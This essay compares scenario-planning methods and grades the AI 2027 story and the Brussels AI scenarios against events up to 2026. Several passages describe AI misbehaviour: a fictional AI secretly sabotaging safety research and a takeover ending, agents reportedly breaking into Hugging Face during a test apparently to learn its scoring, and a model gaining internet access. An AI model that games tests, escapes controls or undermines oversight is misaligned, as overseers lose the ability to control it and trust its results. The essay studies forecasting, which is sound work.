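Lock Step set its pandemic eight years too early, and most of its victims were healthy young adults, whereas Covid-19 mainly killed older people. The scale was reasonably close, with 1.1 million deaths a month in the scenario against about 0.6 million a month in 2020 and 2021, based on the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths. This is a very good result for a two-axis exercise on development aid.

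Britain had ranked pandemic influenza among its gravest risks for more than a decade and had rehearsed for it in 2016, but its public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned to cope with the spread of a flu-like virus and had given little thought to stopping a different one. Including a break may even have made them overconfident, as Mintzberg feared.

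Whether the pandemic was a discontinuity depends on the measure. Rothman and colleagues reserve the word for lasting shifts in structure and exclude disturbances after which a system returns to its old path. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 and were back near their previous level a year later. Omitting the pandemic therefore made almost no difference to a climate scenario, but it left a hospital plan of little use.

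A better way of generating futures would evidently not have helped here, because the scenarios already included a pandemic. The Agency's review cites research showing that managers may reject scenarios that identify threats they have no workable response to. A pandemic is such a threat for most organisations, since few can do much about one alone.

### Consistency as a filter

Both schools require a scenario to be internally consistent, and this requirement might itself keep breaks out. Postma and Liebl made this argument in 2005 against the usual two-axis approach. Before a break happens, one of the most common reasons people think it can't is that it contradicts something else they take for granted. A team that removes contradictions will then remove the break and believe it has improved the set.

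The American natural gas market shows how a scenario team could rule out a break. In 2005 a team would probably have rejected any scenario that combined falling output from ordinary wells with cheap gas, because scarcity raised prices in the market it knew. By 2012 both were true because of shale gas.

Intuitive teams also filter their scenarios, often without writing down a rule. In the VISIONS project, stakeholders thought freely in a two-day workshop. The researchers grouped their ideas into storylines, then dropped some "wild" or highly controversial assumptions and made others more plausible. *Cloudy crystal balls*, which calls for including surprises in scenarios, came from an institute that was reviewing scenarios for VISIONS.

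Suppose a scenario exercise has ten factors, and one state of one factor is a break, such as a collapse in battery costs. Any future that contains the break pairs it with one state of each of the other nine factors. If experts wrongly call each of these pairs impossible 10 per cent of the time, because the break is unfamiliar, that future has a 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, chance of surviving a formal filter. The filter would therefore probably delete that future even if it were the one that actually arrived.

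These errors alone are much less likely to remove the break itself. The experts would have to strike out all three of its pairs with some other factor. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1³ for each factor, or about 1 per cent over all nine. The critics are right, however, if the experts think the break absurd, because they will then strike out everything that touches it.

But a consistency check can also expose a break by showing that the familiar future is inconsistent, as it did for the "most likely" future of Germany's Federal Environment Agency. In the solar example, the matrix produced a break that no expert had entered. A discussion that follows each trend separately may miss both the inconsistency and the new break.

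Postma and Liebl propose a similar remedy, which is to add seemingly paradoxical elements to a scenario on purpose so that the team has to state the assumption that makes them look impossible. For the gas market, that assumption would be "nothing else can replace the ordinary wells", which an engineer could have disputed in 2005. They also suggest that computers may help. Used this way, a consistency test helps the team find questions, and the damage comes from deleting whatever fails it.

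A consistency check is more likely to reveal a break than to remove it if the break works through influences the experts already recognise, as a hidden break does. If the break changes those influences, as shale did, the check counts against it, because the scores describe conditions before the break. A new technology that causes such a change can survive only if someone keeps the rejected combinations and asks what would have to be true for each. This is a lot of work when there are hundreds or thousands of them, and a team that reviews only the combinations that narrowly failed may miss a large break.

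### Method, client and time horizon

Van Notten's figures do not settle this argument. Ten intuitive sets contained breaks even though the intuitive tradition also asks for consistency, so the requirement does not always rule out breaks, at least when people apply it loosely. The figures also do not show what a cross-impact balance would have done, because Weimer-Jehle published the method only in 2006.

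The bigger difficulty is that method varies with other factors, such as who produced the study. In the collection that Greeuw and colleagues reviewed, the four studies that relied on models alone came from bodies such as the OECD, a Dutch government council and an energy research centre. Two of the five studies with surprises were by single authors, McRae and Smith, who did not have to satisfy a ministry. If ministries prefer both models and familiar futures, formal studies will contain few breaks even if the method is not the cause.

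A study's purpose may matter in the same way. A study meant to raise awareness can include an upheaval, while a minister choosing a power station may want a narrower range of scenarios. The time horizon looks less important, since the five studies with surprises looked ahead anywhere from eleven years, in a European Commission study on the year 2010, to about a century, in Smith's.

Twenty-two studies are too few to separate these influences statistically. Even if method, client, purpose and time horizon each have only two values, there are 16 types of study, with an average of fewer than 1.5 studies per type. Quadrupling the sample would help a little, but the studies would still be spread very unevenly across the types, because very few clients commission a cross-impact analysis only to raise awareness.

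An experiment could separate them. A client would give several teams the same question and time horizon, with half the teams using each method, and judges who did not know which method was used would look for breaks in the results. The judges would also have to record the breaks in each set and check them fifteen years later, because a set whose breaks never happen is no better than a set without any. The Agency's review found no study that had checked whether organisations using scenarios coped better with later events.

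## How scenarios of AI made by each method have fared

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of scenario methods on a new technology, but two projects on artificial intelligence (AI) come fairly close, because both describe the next few years as they looked in April 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a detailed story with dates, written by a small group of researchers in the United States. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used morphological analysis to build five scenarios, which Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published that July in *Advanced AI*. Enough time has passed to check the first twenty months of each.

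### A story written forwards

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The group wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept working out what would probably happen next until it reached an ending. It then discarded that story and started again. The group also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

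In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. China begins to merge its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. A month later AI does all the coding, and by December OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Before that, in the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their latest AI is working against them. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to carry on. In one ending the company races ahead and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and humans stay in control.

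*AI 2027* used the intuitive method, since its writers relied on judgement to decide what came next at every step. But Shell wrote several futures to cover a range, whereas the AI Futures Project aimed for "predictive accuracy" and filled its story with dates and figures, so much of *AI 2027* is a forecast in narrative form. The writers chose the title because they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to overtake human experts, though most of them thought it would more likely than not happen later.

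Lifland described a trap in this way of writing in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI safety. Suppose that some wild event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave it out every time. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 0.63,

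or 63 per cent. A story made entirely of likely steps is therefore too calm, which is one way for continuity bias to get into a scenario even if its writers expect upheaval. The group tried to allow for this, and Lifland thinks that it should have put in more strange events.

The group also published numerical forecasts alongside the story, but only some of them shaped it. According to Lifland, the forecasts of computing power came early and went straight into the text. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late. By then, moving the main events to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the writers mostly used these forecasts to explain a choice they had already made.

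Writing the story taught the group about its own beliefs. It spent some time trying to write a happier ending, in which humanity had longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. Every version needed governments to act in ways the writers found implausible. A list of factors would not have shown this difficulty as clearly, because a table can include "long pause" without anyone having to explain how the pause comes about.

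### Nine yes-or-no factors

The Brussels team worked from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then kept nine that seemed to lie in the middle of the chain of causes and to be fairly independent of one another. It left out job losses, for example, as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the nine either happens or does not:

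| Factor | When it counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole of AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer judge its work |
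| Narrow American lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ operations |
| US–China race | Both governments launch huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety treaty | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to restrict the most powerful models |

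Nine such factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team examined two or three factors at a time, removed the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types. It published five scenarios with two endings each. AI progress stalls in "The Plateau", a few companies control AI in "Big AI", and AI improves itself in "Take-off". The other two, "Diplomacy" and "Arms Race", depend on relations between governments.

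The team also used judgement to change the set of scenarios after applying the filter. Twenty outside experts read the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long stand-off was just as plausible, so it became the second ending of that scenario. The team also rewrote one ending of "Take-off" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models. The published scenarios are partly a product of discussion, like many scenarios that scholars would class as formal.

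The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving its scenarios probabilities. By contrast, an earlier morphological study by Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey, *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control* (2023), surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of different outcomes. The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which the centre names as another use of morphological analysis, also come without probabilities. The five scenarios range from one in which AI disappoints to one in which a company releases a system that seems to match human intelligence generally. They describe the world in 2030, so it is too early to judge their accuracy.

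### What the rules removed

The centre printed four of its rules, and anyone can work out what they do. Two of them involve automated research, together with alignment or the race. Those three factors have eight combinations, of which five survive. A rule on front-runners leaves seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, narrow lead and treaty. A rule on open models leaves three of the four combinations of open models and guardrails. The remaining factor, useful agents, is free, so the number left is

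5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

Sorting 210 futures by hand is a lot of work, and the four rules may be only examples, but several of them have odd effects. One removes every future with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, which excludes the world as it was in April 2025. The team's reason was that misalignment matters less while AI is weak. That is a fair reason not to write about alignment in such a future, but it does not make the future impossible.

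The rule on open models contradicts its explanation. The team wrote that it had left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policy. The printed rule instead removes futures in which open models lack adequate guardrails. That would have excluded "Decentralised Mayhem", a published ending in which people strip the safeguards from a strong open model and set off a wave of automated hacking. The team presumably followed its explanation. Either version leaves 210 combinations.

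The rule on front-runners excludes futures without a treaty in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the American lead over China is narrow. If the front-runner is American, such futures are impossible by definition. But a developer that is behind is also "less than a year ahead", so the rule, read literally, also excludes futures in which a Chinese company leads the world by a year. The centre may not have intended this, and a filter can remove this kind of break without anyone noticing.

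Outsiders can see these faults only because the centre published its rules, but they cannot check the drafts that the AI Futures Project threw away.

The centre also dropped "discontinuous take-off" from the nine factors because it thought such a take-off would mainly make misalignment more likely. It had defined the term as a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. Even *AI 2027* would not qualify, since its AI takes nine months to get from automated coding to superintelligence. The set still includes very fast progress in "Take-off", so it does not fail the test of inclusion. But no factor in the table measures speed, so the table does not distinguish a threefold acceleration that leads to superintelligence within a year from one that takes ten years.

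### A race without automated research

The fourth rule excludes futures in which the United States and China begin racing before AI can automate AI research. The centre argued that neither government would treat AI as a top security priority until it was producing explosive gains. The rule removes 42 of the 252 combinations that the other three rules allow. In *AI 2027*, China starts its national project when AI is speeding up algorithmic research by only 50%.

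So far, events fit the centre's view better on this point. In a review of its forecasts after the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that China did not seem to have merged its AI projects or given computing power the priority that the story describes. Kokotajlo estimated at the time that AI made coding about twice as fast, well short of making all AI research three times as fast. But the period had neither a full race nor automated research, so it is a weak test of a rule about one occurring without the other.

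The answer also depends on what counts as a race. The centre's definition covers government investments above $10 billion and far-reaching partnerships with companies. In 2024 China set up a state fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry, and in January 2025 the White House hosted the launch of Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centres. If these count, the race had started before the centre finished its table, but most people would probably want clearer evidence that both governments were aiming for a decisive advantage.

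The rule's reasoning is doubtful in any case, because governments respond to what they fear a rival will achieve as well as to what it has achieved. The United States started the Manhattan Project before anyone had built an atomic bomb. A stricter team would have kept the 42 futures and asked what might frighten two governments into an early race.

### How the story did

Because *AI 2027* gives dates, its writers could measure how far reality had fallen behind. If the story has some measure reaching a given level after six months, and it really takes nine, then reality is moving at two thirds of the story's pace. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February, the group put overall progress on its numerical predictions at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Some examples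 show how mixed the results were:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

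The group's 65 per cent is an average of category scores. The mean of the individual prediction scores is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which it thought mattered less than what AI could do. An error in the group's first published curve for the length of coding task that AI can complete also affects the result. Actual progress was 66 per cent as fast as that curve projected, but 104 per cent as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it.

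At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 become 49, which moves superintelligence to about May 2029. The writers expected the growth of computing power to slow, so they put it later, in mid-2030. Adjusting the dates in this way is useful because a company that had planned around *AI 2027* could have kept the order of events and moved the dates in early 2026, rather than throwing the plan away.

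In its review after the second quarter of 2026, the group raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, with 75 as a rough summary. Part of the rise may come from dropping old predictions from the list, about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The group thought the story's section on early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had been very accurate and the section on mid-2026, about China, was more of a miss. The biggest numerical error was a large overestimate of how many Americans would come to see AI as one of the country's main problems, at least as measured by the survey the group had chosen.

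An independent tally broke the story into 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. The other 22 were only beginning to show or could not yet be tested. Of the 31 with a clear verdict, 27 were on track or better. But an outsider had to decide what counted as a prediction, and many of the predictions were easy to make about a fast-growing industry. The AI Futures Project itself noted that its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it published.

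FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had worked on the group's original forecasts but was more cautious, expecting AI to surpass the best human programmers only in 2032. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, one of its forecasters called the parallels between the scenario and real events unnerving. In the story, training a model to write code also makes it a good hacker. The same month the update appeared, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, a skill that had come from general improvement in coding and reasoning. Like OpenBrain in the story, Anthropic kept the model from the public, giving access to about 40 organisations. FutureSearch moved its own forecast only one year earlier, to 2031.

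Some of the parallels are looser. In the story, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who care about AI safety when the government demands security clearances. FutureSearch compared this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its terms. A government punishing a company is quite different from a company removing its own staff at the government's request, and someone who read the story beforehand would not have predicted the Pentagon's decision from it.

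The writers also kept changing their forecasts. Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top experts was 2028 at publication and later moved to 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Outside critics had found faults in the model behind these dates, and the group corrected some of the faults. A planner should therefore treat the year in the title as the least reliable part of the story.

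### Numbers for the Brussels scenarios

Nobody seems to have graded the Brussels scenarios in the same way, but the Centre for Future Generations attached two yearly figures to each one, and these allow a rough check.

One measure is the score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which 1 matches a strong human solution. The centre started from a best score of 0.75 in 2024. In "Take-off", it reached 1.21 by the end of 2025. In the slow scenarios, the centre assumed steps of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, which would leave the score below 0.9 if there was one step a year. According to Epoch AI, the actual score was 1.13, although this came from only five of the seven tasks. That is much closer to the centre's fastest scenario than to its slowest.

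The other figure is the amount of computation in the largest training run. In the centre's scenarios, it grows each year by a factor of between 2.5 (in "The Plateau") and 3.5 (in "Take-off"), with growth slowing over time. In its February review, the AI Futures Project guessed, though it was very unsure, that no company had trained a model on a substantially larger scale since OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If that is right, the largest run grew more slowly than in any of the five scenarios, while research skills improved about as fast as in the quickest scenario.

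The centre had warned that computation and ability need not rise together, but each of its scenarios pairs faster growth in one with faster growth in the other. The consistency ranking in the climate exercise similarly favoured worlds where everything improved or worsened together. A scenario with strong progress in ability and no growth in the computation used for training would have been more useful. Nothing in the table ruled it out, but the nine factors did not include computation.

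### An earlier story and a crowd of forecasters

Kokotajlo had used the same method in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to write a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions frighteningly accurate.

Kokotajlo started from models that could predict text. He thought the obvious next step was to train them to write it, which gives chatbots. Companies would then train them to write notes to themselves while working out an answer, and later let several of them work together and check one another. These steps happened in roughly that order, and AI assistants arrived in 2026, as he had predicted. His scenario also included training runs costing $100 million. He admits he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

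Other dates were less accurate. The story, written in August 2021, put the American restrictions on selling chips to China in 2024, but they came in October 2022, after 14 months instead of about three years. The prediction was therefore right about the event but wrong about its timing by the 30 per cent rule that Fye and colleagues used. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024, but it got worse. The story's largest miss was a social prediction, that AI propaganda would split the internet, with Western liberals and conservatives using separate technology by 2026. Kokotajlo now thinks this was probably wrong, though he is unsure how much covert influence goes unseen.

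Shell's planners understood exporting governments but misjudged nuclear power. Kokotajlo, by contrast, did well at predicting the next few steps in a technology he knew, and worse at predicting what political groups would do with it and how fast factories would be built. *AI 2027* similarly made mistakes about China and public opinion. These records suggest that an intuitive scenario is most reliable on the subjects its writers know best, so a team that knows only engineering or only politics will probably misjudge much of an AI transition.

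*AI 2027* also invites comparison with people who made ordinary forecasts. The website AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, asked 421 people at the turn of 2025 to predict a series of figures for the end of that year. Their forecasts for the hacking and programming tests were off, and Epoch AI reports mixed results on the other main measures:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
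|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well but were much worse at predicting effects on the world. The story was more accurate on revenue. It had the leading company alone earning $18 billion, more than the forecasters expected from three companies together. Part of their error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure that was several months old. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological and similar weapons, which it did. Many had assumed that AI could not give much help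 to people without expertise.

The forecasters and the story both overestimated public concern about AI. Most of the forecasters worked in AI or had studied it, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. People who think AI is the most important issue of the age apparently find it hard to imagine how little everyone else thinks about it. The survey and the story drew on the same circle of people, so using a survey instead of a story did not remove the bias.

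### Four events of 2026

No published assessment compares *AI 2027* and the Brussels scenarios with the same events. The comparison below is new, and the choice of events and the verdicts are matters of judgement. All four events happened in 2026 and would have seemed remarkable to most people in April 2025. For *AI 2027*, the comparison covers the story up to the committee's choice in October 2027 and the two endings in outline. For the Brussels exercise, it mainly covers the factors, because they are what the formal method contributed, while a writer can add any event to a story afterwards.

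**Famous proofs.** In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, and OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. *AI 2027* includes no comparable event, although it gives the reason to expect one. It explains that companies can improve a model by letting it work on a problem at great expense, then training a cheaper model to match the best answers, and that this works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics. *AI 2027* applies the idea to coding because its focus is AI that improves AI. None of the nine Brussels factors concerns scientific discovery.

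**Code.** Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's new code in September 2026, as Infobae reported in October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. *AI 2027* anticipated this very well. In its story, every OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs in January 2027, and coding needs no humans two months later. The Brussels table covers the change less precisely, because a model could write nearly all of a company's code without making its research three times faster. Researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. "Big AI" assumes that agents transform coding while people supervise them.

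In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that its model might be able to escape and hack into other servers, but the model does not do so. Later models in the story behave well openly while secretly sabotaging safety research. *AI 2027* therefore anticipated the ability and a similar motive, since its AI also learns to chase good scores, but it had the misbehaviour come later and be quieter. The Brussels factor for guardrails covers people misusing AI. An agent that attacks a company on its own initiative fits better under the alignment factor,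 though that factor records only whether a reliable method exists.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In *AI 2027* the safety team asks for a halt in September 2027, and in one of the endings the company does slow down. The story's date is about a year too late. Counting from April 2025, the real pause came after 17 months and the story's request after about 30, which is again outside the 30 per cent margin. The Brussels team's long list included a related factor, a company crossing one of its own danger thresholds without the safeguards that should be in place, but the team cut it because it was unsure whether the company would really stop. In "Diplomacy" an AI incident slows the training of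 large models, but not before late 2027.

| Event | *AI 2027* | The nine Brussels factors |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves famous conjectures | Missing | No factor |
| AI writes most of a company's code | Included, with good timing | Partly covered by automated research |
| Agents attack a company during a test | Ability included, attack missing | Only indirectly, through alignment |
| A company pauses training | Included, about a year late | Cut from the long list |

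The story did better overall, mainly because of the result on code. It did worst on mathematics, where the forecasters' survey had come close by asking how well AI would do on very hard problems. Those problems had known answers, so a good score did not mean AI had proved anything new.

A test like this also counts only events that happened, so it misses false alarms. *AI 2027* had China nationalising AI research by mid-2026, which its writers acknowledge was a miss. In "The Plateau", a scenario by Özcan and colleagues, AI progress levels off by late 2026, with too little good data and too little money for larger models. This was wrong about 2026, but it did little damage to the set because four other scenarios did not share the mistake. A single story offers no such alternatives. If AI had stalled in 2025, almost everything in *AI 2027* after its first few pages would have been useless,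 and the Brussels set would have looked well judged.

### Why the two are hard to compare

The AI Futures Project was trying to be accurate, while the Centre for Future Generations was trying to give policymakers a range of situations to think about. Judging both by how well they matched events therefore favours the AI Futures Project's story. A minister might learn more about treaties from the Centre's "Diplomacy" scenario than from a story in which diplomats do little until it is too late, even if that story gets more dates right.

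The story also contains many more specific claims, so it has more chances to match a real event. Someone looking for the attack on Hugging Face in *AI 2027* will find a hacking model, an escape plan and an agent that cheats on its tests, and can choose whichever seems closest, while the nine factors offer no similar choice.

The teams were not independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland were both among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. The centre drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story when choosing its factors, and used the computing forecasts from *AI 2027* as a ceiling for its own. Such contact tends to make the two sets of scenarios alike, and may explain why neither emphasized mathematics. Some of the centre's success with fast scenarios may also be due to *AI 2027*.

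Fame also affects which scenarios get scrutiny. *AI 2027* is one of many stories that people have written about AI, and others get much less. The group offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than the group had hoped. He put the attention *AI 2027* received at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. People also read it partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 story had turned out well. An average story by an average writer, chosen before anyone knew the outcome, would surely do worse, but nobody has collected a sample to find out how much worse.

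It is even harder to tell whether either work left anyone better prepared. Lifland believes that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* have a clearer idea of what might go wrong. He also says that many readers fixated on the year 2027, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the writers' median estimate. There is no comparable account of what policymakers did with the Brussels scenarios.

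The main difficulty is that Kokotajlo both wrote the 2021 story and led the work on *AI 2027*, so the two good results may be due more to his skill than to the method of writing stories. Lifland is also an unusually good forecaster, and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND. If the two of them had filled in a morphological table in April 2025, they would probably have included automated coding and might well have kept the speed of take-off, and the formal method would now have a better record.

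## What fast AI progress demands of a scenario method

Some features of AI progress make every scenario method harder to use, however skilled the writers are. AI changes a great deal during a scenario exercise, speeds up the research that improves it, and does things that nobody thought to include in the scenarios. Governments and companies also have to make decisions about AI before they can tell which scenario is unfolding.

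### How quickly a team can revise

The Queensland University of Technology's *Outsmarting uncertainty* puts the length of a typical scenario exercise at 12 to 18 months. The Centre for Future Generations spent about eight months on its AI scenarios, revising them as major developments came in, and published them three months later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding shifted by more than a year in a single quarterly update. Scenarios that take a year to write may therefore rely on dates their writers no longer believe.

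The cost of revising depends on the method. Suppose a team with nine yes-or-no factors, like CFG's, wants to add a tenth, whether AI makes major scientific discoveries:

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Narrative | Follow the effects through every later event and rewrite the ones that change |
| Factor table | Judge 36 new pairs of states, while the number of combinations doubles to 1,024 |
| Cross-impact matrix | Fill in 72 new scores |

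At the pace of the climate workshop, the 72 new scores would take 40 minutes, and rescoring the whole matrix of 360 would take less than three and a half hours. Bringing the experts together, settling their disagreements and writing up the remaining futures takes longer. A formal team that publishes stories also has to rewrite them. Stories are easiest to revise when only the pace of events has changed, because readers can stretch the timeline on their own, as they could with *AI 2027*.

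A computer can repeat the whole search in seconds if someone has already written the rules. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that works from a list of possible events and the conditions under which each can happen. The analyst takes the starting situation from news and trade data, chooses which outcomes matter and limits how many events a story may contain. The program then returns one chain of events for every outcome it can reach. It took 8.4 seconds for possible wars among six countries and less than a tenth of a second for each of four shipping routes. But the war example needed 65 kinds of action written by hand. A new kind of AI system might change the rules, and analysts would then have to repeat the slow work of writing them.

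### When AI speeds up AI research

Morphological analysis cannot represent a loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research improves AI, because the team judges only whether two states can coexist. CFG also chose its nine factors to be as independent as possible, so it reduced the loop to a single factor, automated AI research. In the original cross-impact analysis, two events can raise each other's chances, but each event can happen only once, so the loop cannot repeat.

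Cross-impact balance does better, because it can show whether a feedback loop between AI ability and research speed takes hold. Suppose AI's ability is either modest or strong, and research is either normal or fast. Strong ability and fast research favour each other, as do modest ability and normal research, so each pair forms a consistent future. If a new training method makes AI strong, and nobody can unlearn it, research speeds up and the system stays in the future with strong ability and fast research. But the method can't show how much further the loop goes, because its table contains no state above "strong" or "fast".

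Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019), in *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’*, give an algorithm for testing how easily one future turns into another. It lets each factor move to any state whose total score is within a set number of points of the current state's, then lets the system settle again. Their invented example of trade, security and economic growth had 36 combinations, of which four were consistent. With a threshold of three points, the four merged into two pairs, because the futures in each pair readily turned into each other. An AI team could use the same test to see how small a push would turn slow progress into fast progress, but not when that would happen.

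Timing requires a quantitative model. Measure progress in years of research at today's speed, and suppose that each such year adds a fraction k of today's speed. After p years' worth of progress, research runs at 1 + kp times its present speed, and the time taken to get there is

t = ln(1 + kp) / k.

Ten years' worth of progress takes 5.0 years if k is 0.25 and 3.6 years if k is 0.5. A yes-or-no factor would treat these cases alike, although a government would have 17 months less to respond in the second. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project substantially revised in December 2025, is a much fuller attempt to estimate when AI will automate research tasks and how quickly progress would then accelerate. Its forecasts depend on the strength of the feedback, which is hard to measure in advance.

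Story writers can follow a loop turn by turn, but unless they do sums like these, they are guessing how much faster each turn is than the last. A team can also draw the loop, and a handbook for scenario writers from the Dutch public health institute RIVM describes diagrams in which arrows show how factors reinforce or weaken one another. It warns that building them with stakeholders takes a lot of time, so a better account of feedback can make the exercise even slower.

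### States that nobody has listed

The closed-list objection is especially strong for AI, as CFG's omission of scientific discovery showed. Methods that vary the links between factors do not solve this problem. Ross drew the scores in a German energy matrix at random 500 times to look for unexpected outcomes. High emissions resulted in 2.8 per cent of the runs, but that state was already in the matrix. Ross says missing factors are outside the method's scope, and suggests finding new ones through workshops or including candidate factors in some runs but not others.

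Listing events instead of end states leaves more room for surprise, because a program can combine them in an order that nobody has considered. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested this by starting their program from the state of the world on 1 January 2021. In its eight scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had actually gone to war (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten had. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2 per cent of the time.

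The researchers wrote the rules after the wars had happened, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The program's stories were also less accurate than their endings. In its story leading up to the Russian invasion, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, whereas Iran in fact supplied Russia with drones.

In the shipping example, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea. They missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 because a scenario needed at least six events to reach a stoppage, and the researchers had allowed only five. The stoppage was on their list, so limiting the length of scenarios can exclude a discontinuity as effectively as leaving out a factor.

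No method can guarantee that it will list every future state of AI, but a team can notice new ones sooner by reviewing its factors regularly. With quarterly reviews, a development the team failed to foresee enters the analysis within three months, which is soon enough for all organisations except those that needed earlier warning.

### Language models as scenario builders

Language models can remove much of the work from such reviews. The OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in mid-2025, and 63 per cent used AI to develop scenarios, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*. QUT reports that a government pilot cut staff hours by 60 to 70 per cent and produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. The pilot's figures are evidence of faster work, but nobody has shown that the extra scenarios contained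 more discontinuities.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* goes furthest in handing the formal method over to AI. One model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, played five experts on Germany's energy transition. It was instructed to be argumentative and to record dissent before reaching agreement. It chose 15 factors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores, and gave each score a confidence level. Ten simulated stakeholders, including an industry representative and a trade unionist, then chose one of 10,000 simulated pathways. According to the paper, the process takes days instead of months, and it leaves a transcript of more than 250,000 words that anyone can check.

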